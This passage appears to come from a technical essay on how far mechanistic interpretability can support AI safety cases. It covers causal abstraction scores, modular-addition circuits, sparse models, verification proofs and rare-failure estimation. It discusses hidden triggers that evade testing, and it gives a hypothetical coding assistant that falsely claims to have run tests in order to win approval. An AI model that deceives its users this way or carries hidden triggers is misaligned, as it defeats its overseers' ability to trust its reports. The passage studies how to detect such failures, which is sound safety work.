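The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that any ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton (a simple machine that steps from one state to another). By his argument, a rock has run the automaton if we label the states it passes through in a minute with the states the automaton would pass through. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

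David Chalmers replied that these labels describe only what actually happened. A system that implements a computation must also be one that would have made the right transitions if it had started in other states. If the computation's state has several parts, each must correspond to a distinct part of the system, and those parts must have the right causal relations to each other. Putnam's labelling of the rock meets neither requirement.

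Causal abstraction is in effect a precise version of this reply, since an interchange intervention tests what would have happened if one part had been different. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because it still holds when Chalmers's conditions are met. Under the contrived map, the network responds correctly to hypothetical changes, and the variables occupy separate places, although only in coordinates that the map creates.

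They accept the conclusion. In their view, the network does implement the algorithm, because anyone who has the map can use it to change the network's activations and get the answer that the algorithm predicts, whereas nobody can control a rock by relabelling it. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs, and perhaps after further training. To do that reliably, it has to use representations "native to how the system works". For instance, if a child who can compare shapes and faces has learned the general algorithm for pairs, the child should also be able to do the task with up and down arrows.

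There is some evidence that contrived maps generalise less well than better ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, it had low accuracy on sentences with another set. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's answers to altered questions, such as one about prices in a different currency.

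They also say that Sutter and colleagues found the contrived maps strikingly hard to learn. This is true of one algorithm for the pairs task, where even the flexible map stayed at about 50%. But scores were nearly perfect for other algorithms on that task and for the random language models, so being easy to learn doesn't indicate that a map is genuine.

The appeal to generalisation answers the philosophical problem better than the safety problem. Testing an explanation on new names can show that it carries over to new names, but not that it holds for a trigger phrase nobody thought to test. A formal criterion for "native" representations might help, but Geiger, Harding and Icard don't offer one, and they expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between systems and tasks.

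### More than one algorithm

Restricting the map may still leave several possible explanations. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and others showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Two algorithms that both match the network's outputs on every input in *X* give the same outputs there, so either can support an absence claim about *X*. If researchers have tested only a sample, the algorithms may give different outputs on the rest of *X*, and equal scores give no reason to trust one over the other. It also matters to a developer who wants to monitor a particular variable, because an equally good explanation may locate that variable elsewhere or omit it.

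In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without having to choose which algorithm it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't seem to affect the task, then compare activations. If a network's activations are no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network, the two networks probably share an algorithm.

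Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers they had programmed to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list first and others counted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity score averaged 0.43 among the different sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with Mary and John, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. They hope researchers could explain a small model and then apply the explanation to a larger one that uses the same algorithm. This could save a lot of work, but if the explanation leaves something out, the omission could carry over to the larger model. Suppose two adding networks differ only in the extra unit from the exception example. Their activations would be the same on every pair except (41, 87), so a comparison that missed that pair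 would treat them as equivalent.

### How far to trust the score

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested interchange intervention accuracy and more than thirty other measures on simulated systems, ranging from a gas to a 1970s microprocessor, whose correct explanations were known. They broke these explanations in controlled ways, and measures based on causal abstraction were the best at telling good explanations from broken ones. But in six smaller experiments, each with a subtle planted fault, interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the faults. It compares only outputs, so it can miss errors in the intermediate variables, and it assumes that the leftover activations don't matter.

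Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, also scrambles whatever the map leaves out and checks whether anything changes. It detected all six faults. They warn that it tests only the map it is given, and that someone could still make a map complicated enough to pass.

The number of tests needed to expose a fault depends mainly on how rare the fault is. Méloux and colleagues built transformers that rank the numbers in a list, and paired them with an explanation that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. In a random list of ℓ different numbers, this happens one time in ℓ, and the number of interventions needed to expose the error grew in proportion to ℓ. In general, refuting an explanation that is wrong on a fraction *p* of inputs takes on the order of 1/*p* interventions, however large the network is. This is encouraging for ordinary errors in large models, but a failure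 that only one prompt triggers could take an impractical number of interventions to find.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) attaches confidence bounds to these scores. The evaluator first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers. The bounds remain valid even if the evaluator checks results as they arrive and stops early, or focuses on interventions that seem likely to fail and reweights the results to compensate.

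As with circuits, the score depends heavily on how researchers intervene. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee compressed one layer from 512 units to 256. The compressed version agreed with the original 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped in a test, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says the bounds concern how accurately the score has been estimated and can't show whether the abstraction captures the right causal structure.

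### 163 million swaps

Suppose researchers propose that the exception network stores its first number in one group of units and its second number in another, then adds the two modulo 113. To test this, they run the network on a source pair and copy the first group's activations into a run on a base pair. If the proposal is right, the network should output the source's first number plus the base's second, modulo 113. With 12,769 possible pairs, there are 163,047,361 ordered combinations of base and source.

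If the extra unit reads the stored numbers, it switches on whenever the source's first number is 41 and the base's second number is 87. The other two numbers can be anything, so this happens in 113 × 113 = 12,769 combinations. The network gets all of these wrong and the rest right, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 99.992%, the same as its ordinary accuracy. If the unit reads the inputs directly, it switches on only when the base is (41, 87). This also happens in 12,769 combinations, but the network may get some of them right.

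The swaps do offer a new way to find the error. If the unit reads the stored numbers, combining the base (5, 87) with the source (41, 9) exposes the error, although the network adds both pairs correctly. This could be useful with a language model, because researchers may be able to combine two internal conditions by copying activations even if they can't write a prompt that produces both. But a random swap is no more likely to reveal the error than a random pair was. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the researchers would need about 38,000 swaps, each of which involves running the network twice. Testing every pair would take only 12,769 runs.

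Scrambling the leftovers, as Méloux and colleagues recommend, works better here. The extra unit is a leftover because the proposed algorithm has no variable for it. Forcing it on makes other sums come out wrong, so the researchers would learn, without ever entering 41 and 87, that they had omitted something that can change the answer. They still wouldn't know when the unit switches on by itself. In a large model, scrambling the leftovers will probably change something almost every time, so this test would also flag a great many harmless parts.

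Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network much like this one, which follows a simple algorithm on all but one input. They say that, strictly speaking, it implements a different algorithm that includes the exception. But they think the simple one may explain more, partly because it lets us call the odd answer a mistake. That preference is sensible in cognitive science, but a safety case needs the algorithm with the exception, and nobody can write that algorithm down before finding the exception.

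If researchers tested all 163,047,361 combinations and found no mismatch, they could conclude that the network never adds wrongly. It wouldn't matter whether their map was contrived, because the outputs would have to match under any map. But this conclusion would rest entirely on the 12,769 combinations whose base and source are the same, which are just the ordinary inputs. The other 163 million or so would support a separate claim, that changing the stored first number changes the sum as predicted. This would be useful to anyone who wants to monitor or edit the network.

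For a language model, a high score on a random sample supports only a claim about how often the algorithm matches the model on inputs and swaps like those in the sample. Applying the algorithm to other inputs is a prediction, which deserves more confidence if the algorithm has already made correct predictions about inputs unlike those used to find it. Even many such successes provide little evidence about a mechanism that was inactive in all of those tests.

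## What does an algorithm that people can understand add?

An algorithm can match a network in every causal test that researchers try and still be too complicated for anyone to follow. The most demanding of the informal standards also requires someone to work out from the network's weights what the network does, and to explain it well enough that another person could predict its behaviour. Researchers have met this standard, or come close, for a few small networks, and in some cases they then predicted failures that nobody had seen. But their explanations usually cover only part of the network and leave out the parts that don't fit.

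### Adding by rotation

The best-known success is on the same task as the exception example. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network first memorised those pairs. Much later in training, it also got nearly all the other pairs right, so it must have learned a general method.

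The method was rotation, which can be pictured on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 60 is at 191.2 degrees and 70 is at 223.0. Their angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees. The mark at 54.2 degrees is 17, the right answer.

The network stores a number's position on the dial as a cosine and a sine. Let *w* = 2π*k*/113, where the whole number *k* sets how far round the dial each step goes. To add *a* and *b*, the network does the following:

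1. It looks up cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. Its attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer *c*, its output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.
4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

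It needs several dials because two answers can be close together on a single dial. With *k* = 14, the answers 17 and 25 are only 3.19 degrees apart, since eight steps of 14 marks come to 112, one short of a full turn. With *k* = 35 they are 172 degrees apart, so that dial rules out 25.

Nanda and colleagues found that removing any of the five frequencies from the network's outputs made its performance much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing those 433 with their formulas increased the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. The other 79 neurons fitted less well, and the researchers left them unchanged in that test.

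### How the story changed

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used another method. They called the rotation method the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Pairs with the same sum have halfway points on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The two methods give each possible answer *c* a different score:

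- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*));
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor in the pizza formula is close to zero when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. The midpoint of both pairs is the centre, so a pizza network with one circle can't tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Networks make up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues cut one pizza network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

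Both kinds of network got every answer right in validation, so you couldn't tell them apart by counting errors. But someone who knows that a network uses the pizza algorithm also knows which input pairs it is most likely to get wrong.

Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. The researchers left the other networks for future study.

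Even the distinction between clocks and pizzas is now disputed. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of trained networks and finds that supposed clocks and pizzas arrange their inputs in almost the same disc. It concludes that the clock, as Zhong's team defined it, "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a more general algorithm that covers both, in which the network splits the problem into several smaller ones and picks the answer that fits them all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier work hadn't fully explained how the neurons combine. In its account of two-layer networks, each neuron gives a noisy signal, and the noise cancels out when the network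 combines the signals, in effect by a vote.

The 2023 claim that these networks use waves of a few frequencies still holds. But the account of how the networks combine those waves has changed, even though Nanda's team had described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered.

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about networks that learn to combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing any two in a row has the same result as doing a single one of the 120. Bilal Chughtai and others claimed in 2023 that such networks represent shuffles as matrices and multiply them. Dashiell Stander and others argued that the neurons instead sort shuffles into families, such as all those that move a given card to a given place. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) that both groups had described real properties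 of individual neurons, but that neither had worked out how the neurons produce an answer. Their own account combines the two, and they claim it explains only about half of the 100 networks they trained.

They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew the family account couldn't fit, and the results still supported that account. This kind of causal test can therefore support a readable explanation that is false.

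An algorithm that people can understand can also perform better than the network it is meant to describe. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports on networks trained on addition with so many wrong labels that they never learned to generalise. Their weights still contained traces of the wave pattern. When the researchers built a tidy version of the algorithm from those traces, it got 95.8% of sums right, while the networks themselves got 0.40%.

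### Arithmetic in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock in three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

All three models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with four circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that helix into an answer. To test this explanation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's real activations with a fitted helix. The fitted helix raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations.

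This is good evidence that the helix matters for addition. It explains less about some other tasks, including integer division and multiplying by 1.5. The patching experiments used only sums that GPT-J had answered correctly, so they provide little evidence about the roughly 1,950 it got wrong, which a perfect clock would have got right. Nikankin and others argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons, and a model could use both methods.

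*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites newer work in which Llama 3.1 8B used the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The paper argues that finding a general mechanism like this is a reason to trust the model on sums nobody has tried, but only as long as the mechanism continues to control the output. Showing that this condition holds is usually the hard part of making a safety case.

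### Models built to be readable

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. The researchers worked through three of the circuits by hand, which took roughly a day each.

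One circuit controls whether a model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and makes the model write two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Anyone who understands this algorithm can work out how to fool the model. A very long list lowers the average, so the model should close a nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment had the opposite effect, making the model write two brackets where one was correct. Long lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability, which the researchers hadn't analysed in this way.

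The explanation still isn't complete. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out have another 1,217. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to explain a frontier model fully this way. They suggest pairing a sparse model with an ordinary one on a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving deception, and think this could help with safety cases.

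Later work supports this idea. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can understand many individual weights in weight-sparse transformers, but not in ordinary ones.

### Why a person has to understand it

An explanation that people can follow is useful partly because it helps them see where to look for failures, as the bracket circuit shows. But this may not always require a person, since a program could use the algorithm to search for inputs that produce bad outputs, perhaps more thoroughly than a person would.

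The other reason is that many safety claims use human concepts. "The network never gives a wrong sum" is a claim about outputs, and a computer can check it without a description of what sums are for. But outputs alone can't show that a model doesn't deceive its users, because whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what produced it.

Suppose two coding assistants write identical reports, each falsely saying that it ran the tests. In the first model, nothing in the activations records whether the tests ran, and the model claims they did because such reports usually end that way. In the second, an activation tracks whether the tests ran, and the model writes the false sentence because a different part of it predicts that the user will then approve the work. Most people would call the first report a mistake and the second deception.

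Interventions can show that the activation tracks the tests and that the predicted approval affects the report, but not that this process should be called "deception". Somebody has to decide that, either by examining the process or by writing a definition in advance. Some cases will be hard, such as a model that tracks only whether anyone is likely to check. Developers could delegate the decision to another AI model, but they would then need to know that it applies the concept of deception as people do.

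A person has to find the process first, but then needs to understand it only well enough to classify it. Software can check how the rest of the network affects it.

### Labels for random networks

People can't label millions of features by hand, so researchers usually use a language model. It reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. A model then uses only the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and the score depends on how often it is right. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used this kind of test on single neurons and reports a score of 0.866 for a sparse model and 0.565 for an ordinary one, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

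Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a similar test to sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features of the random networks often scored about as well as those of the trained ones, especially in the larger models. A control that replaced the input with fresh noise for every token scored close to chance, so the test does not give high scores to everything.

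The usual scores probably measure structure in the text, much of which remains after the text passes through a network with random weights. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. Heap and colleagues think that the scores miss this difference in abstractness, and recommend comparing every result with the same result from a random network.

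A high score, like an accurate probe, doesn't show that the network uses the feature. If a developer finds a feature labelled "deception", the label justifies running interventions on it but not yet building a monitor around it.

### When a readable explanation deserves trust

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect what philosophers of science call explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three especially important for choosing between explanations that already give a real causal mechanism:

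- simplicity, which they measure in several ways, including the length of the explanation in bits;
- fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to data that nobody had when they devised it;
- being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation *E* would increase log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*), where Acc(*E*) is the probability it gives to the data it was based on and *k*(*E*) is its complexity.

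The account of the bracket circuit is fruitful, because it correctly predicted a failure on long lists. The pizza formula is hard to vary, because removing its extra factor turns it into the clock formula, which explains about 75% of the variation in one network's outputs instead of about 99%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that explanations based on sparse autoencoders are easier to vary, since researchers can keep adding features, some of which barely affect what the model does. They also fault circuit explanations for rarely using the same parts to explain several behaviours.

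These are sensible reasons to believe an explanation's claims, but much weaker reasons to believe that it is complete, and simplicity can favour an omission. Two possible explanations of the exception network are "it adds modulo 113" and "it adds modulo 113, except on (41, 87)". Specifying the pair and the wrong answer takes about 20 bits. If the simpler explanation includes a random error rate of one in 12,769, it loses about 22 bits of accuracy on the data from all the pairs, including the bad one. The two explanations are therefore almost tied, even for someone who has seen the error. For someone who hasn't, the exception adds 20 bits of complexity without explaining any of the data they have seen.

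The tests that supported the rotation account would also hide the error. In the test that reduced the loss by 70%, Nanda and colleagues kept only 40 of the 12,769 waves that make up the network's outputs. An effect on a single pair is spread evenly over all 12,769 waves, so keeping only 40 would shrink it to 0.3% of its size. The network would then answer 41 + 87 correctly and its loss would fall, which the researchers could reasonably take as support for their explanation. Their data would already have included the wrong answer, because calculating the waves requires the network's output on every pair.

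Someone reading the weights can still find the error if they also check the neurons that don't fit the formula well. By working through the extra unit's weights, they would see that it switches on only for 41 and 87 and pushes the answer away from 15, so they would know about the mistake without running the network on that pair. A patient person could check every neuron in a network of 512, but the extra unit would most likely have been among the 79 that didn't fit well.

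## Can an explanation be turned into a proof or a probability bound?

Someone who reads the exception network's weights could miss the extra unit if they aren't patient enough. A stricter standard replaces the reader's judgement with a program that takes the weights and an explanation and calculates a guarantee about the network's behaviour. Researchers have done this for a few tiny networks. Others think proof is too demanding a standard for a large model, so they try to estimate how often it would fail, even if the failures are too rare to turn up in tests. Both approaches need a mathematical definition of failure, which is easy to write for a wrong sum but very hard to write for deception.

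### Proofs built on explanations

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write a program called a verifier, which returns a lower bound on a network's accuracy. In the version that Wu and colleagues used for networks that combine shuffles, the verifier *V* takes the weights θ and an explanation π. If α(θ) is the network's true accuracy over all inputs, the verifier must satisfy

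*V*(θ, π) ≤ α(θ) for every θ and every π.

Once researchers have proved this inequality, running the verifier on a particular network proves a bound for that network. Because the inequality holds for every π, a false explanation can make the bound uselessly low but not incorrect. Faithfulness scores and causal tests don't prevent a false explanation from leading to an incorrect conclusion.

Two simple verifiers give a lower bound on a network's accuracy without any explanation. One always returns 0, which is correct but uninformative (a "vacuous" bound). The other runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy, which may take far too long. A good explanation should allow a high bound with much less computation. Gross and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by how short a proof it permits and how close the bound comes to the true accuracy.

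### The largest of four numbers

They tried this on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, a task with 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and on average the networks got 99.92% of inputs right. Each network has a single attention head, which gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the integer just below it and copies whatever it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number.

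The team wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Strategy | Operations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use all of it | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second strategy avoids checking every list of four. In this kind of network, if the answer is right for certain simplified lists, it must also be right for the full one. To cover the list 12, 30, 55, 20, for example, the verifier checks lists ending in 20 that contain only 55, 20 and 12, or only 55, 20 and 30.

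The fastest strategies also simplify parts of the network's calculation, then assume that whatever they have ignored does as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts with average or random values, so a part that rarely matters hardly affects the score, whereas a pessimal ablation counts the most damage that part could do.

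### Sums and shuffles

Earlier accounts of modular addition did not explain how the MLP layer worked. Researchers knew what it computed because they had run it on every pair of inputs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the layer works in networks that add modulo 59 by the pizza method. They found that each neuron in effect contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate the whole area, which is the score the network needs.

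That area has an exact formula, so the researchers could bound the approximation error for all pairs at once, using only the widths and positions of the rectangles. Their bounds on the relative error ranged from 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, but the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. The bounds are loose because the researchers had no quick way to account for how an excess of rectangles in one place offsets a shortage nearby. The bounds also apply only to this step, so they don't guarantee that the network's answers are right.

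Wu and colleagues did get guarantees about answers. With the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, there are 14,400 pairs of shuffles to combine. Their verifier works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which it scores the right answer above every other answer. The explanation implies that this margin is the same for all pairs, so one run is enough.
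3. For each pair, calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the limit. The real network must be right on all of these.

This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every pair. The average guarantee over 100 networks was 50.4%, but about half the networks got a guarantee near 100% and the rest got 0%. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of these networks didn't fit the explanation. Among the 55 networks without this mismatch, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

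A verifier based on the rival account, in which neurons sort shuffles into families, could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against the account, because whoever turns an informal explanation into a proof has to choose how, and may be too pessimistic. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a low one is against it.

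For at least one network, the guarantee was exactly 100%. This proves an absence claim, that the network gives no wrong answer on any of the 14,400 pairs, and the proof relies on an explanation of how the network works. The result is impressive, although a brute-force check of the same claim would have taken only about two seconds.

### Errors that multiply

The main obstacle to doing this for larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. In their networks, the attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices together. One simple pattern approximates the product very well, since it is about 620 times as strong as the next. But if the verifier saves time by approximating each matrix before multiplying, it has to allow for the separate errors combining in the worst possible way. That allowance is orders of magnitude larger than the real error,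 which makes the guarantee worthless. The real errors don't combine this way, but Gross and colleagues know no way to show that without multiplying out the matrices.

Depth makes this worse. Let *K*ₗ be the most by which layer *l* can magnify a difference in its input, and let δₗ be the new error that the explanation introduces there. Then the allowance after layer *l* is

εₗ = *K*ₗεₗ₋₁ + δₗ.

If each layer could double an error, the worst-case bound for an initial error of 0.001 would exceed a billion after 40 layers, even if the real error stayed tiny throughout.

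*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this formula to try to automate the proofs, which researchers have so far had to design by hand for each task. It starts from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with one list of features. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the method gives an informative bound for a single MLP layer but a vacuous one for the whole model. The proof treats each neuron as if one feature controlled it, but on average the strongest feature supplies only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. A change to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. That should tighten the bound, but not nearly enough to make it informative for the whole model.

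Ayonrinde and Jaburi call informative bounds of this kind a "gold standard" for evaluating explanations, and say nobody yet knows how to get them for much larger models. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason why noise doesn't build up across layers. If they are right, better interpretability won't remove the obstacle, and researchers will have to accept something weaker than proof.

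### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out an alternative. The Center, which also funded Gross and colleagues' work, wants to estimate how often a network fails by reasoning about its structure. A proof must allow for the worst case in anything it leaves out, whereas the Center's heuristic explanations treat quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

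Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is about 10^−18. About three million samples would be enough to estimate the three probabilities, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take around 10^18. But if the explanation is wrong and one hidden trigger makes all three conditions hold together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

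The Center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that with the right explanation such reasoning can always do at least as well as random sampling. Averaging a network's output over *n* random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by *n*. The Center conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than its weights, that lets an estimator achieve the same error in about the same time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic". The Center has no formal definition of this word, but uses it to mean deducing the answer from the network's structure instead of assuming that the tested inputs are typical. If a hundred inputs all give 1 and the explanation contains no reason for this, a mechanistic estimator doesn't extrapolate the result to other inputs.

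Unlike the explanations that most interpretability researchers look for, these could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, because only the estimator has to use them. In the version that the Center hopes to apply, a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, and the estimator uses it without having to check it. The estimates are accurate on average over the random choices made in training, so an estimate for one particular network can be badly wrong, which a verifier's bound cannot be.

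### Outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the Center's ideas on transformer language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on each of eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model runs, so ordinary sampling would rarely produce any given one of these tokens.

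One approach, importance sampling, looks for inputs that make the token likely, uses them more often and corrects for having done so. If *p* is the original distribution and *q* the new one, then

P(*M*(*x*) = *t*) = 𝔼[ (*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) · **1**{*M*(*x*) = *t*} ], with *x* drawn from *q*.

An input that comes up 1,000 times as often as it should therefore counts for a thousandth each time.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. Its better version records the model's final activations on random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The method then calculates the share of these that would produce the token.

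Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling fails if the search finds no inputs that produce the output, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) has the same weakness. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, and a secret trigger phrase could be just as hard to find. The probability of the hash is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

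*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out a different weakness of extrapolation. Uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other, and recombining them then biases the estimate. For example, if *x* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it is uncorrelated with *x*² even though it determines *x*². Wu and Hilton's test of both methods was also easy, because they chose each input token independently and considered only single-token outputs. The behaviour that worries safety researchers usually involves long texts or a series of actions.

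The Alignment Research Center then turned to untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that calculates the means, variances and higher-order statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. According to the Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*n* to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as *n* samples need.

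This is the best evidence so far that analysing weights can beat testing. But the method depends on the weights being random. Training creates specific relationships between activations that the method doesn't track, and a mechanism for deceiving evaluators would be one of them. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the Center's executive director gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The plan depends on explanations not being much harder to find than the behaviour they explain, which the director thinks is less likely than not.

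### One bad pair

The simplest verifier for the exception network, running it on all 12,769 pairs, is also the best. It proves that the network gets 12,768 right and shows which one it gets wrong. Nobody can do this for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 inputs of exactly 20 tokens. A computer that checked a trillion inputs per second would need about 10^82 seconds to check them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

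A faster verifier would still have to account for the extra unit, which is in the weights even if the explanation mentions only that the network adds by rotation. If the verifier allows for the same effect on every pair, the guarantee could fall to 0%, because the unit might make any sum wrong. If it calculates from the unit's weights that only the pair 41 and 87 switches the unit on, the guarantee could be as high as 99.992%. In either case, the verifier can't certify that the network is always right.

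A heuristic estimate gives less protection. If the explanation includes the unit, the estimator can multiply the chance that the first number is 41 by the chance that the second is 87 (each one in 113) and get the correct failure rate of one in 12,769. If the explanation leaves the unit out, the estimate may be zero, and there may be no sign that anything is missing.

Even a true and very high lower bound on accuracy can allow some errors. If *X* contains *N* inputs, the bound rules out every error only if it is higher than 1 − 1/*N*. With 10^94 inputs, a guarantee of 99.9999% accuracy allows up to 10^88 errors.

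Similarly, a failure probability of 10^−18 over those inputs would mean that 10^76 of them are bad, and an attacker needs to find only one. For accidental failures, though, such an estimate would be very reassuring. A service with a million requests a day would fail, on average, once in nearly three billion years, as long as its users' inputs resembled the ones in the calculation. By the 3/*n* rule, getting a bound that low from tests alone would take 3 × 10^18 trials without a failure.

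### Defining the harm

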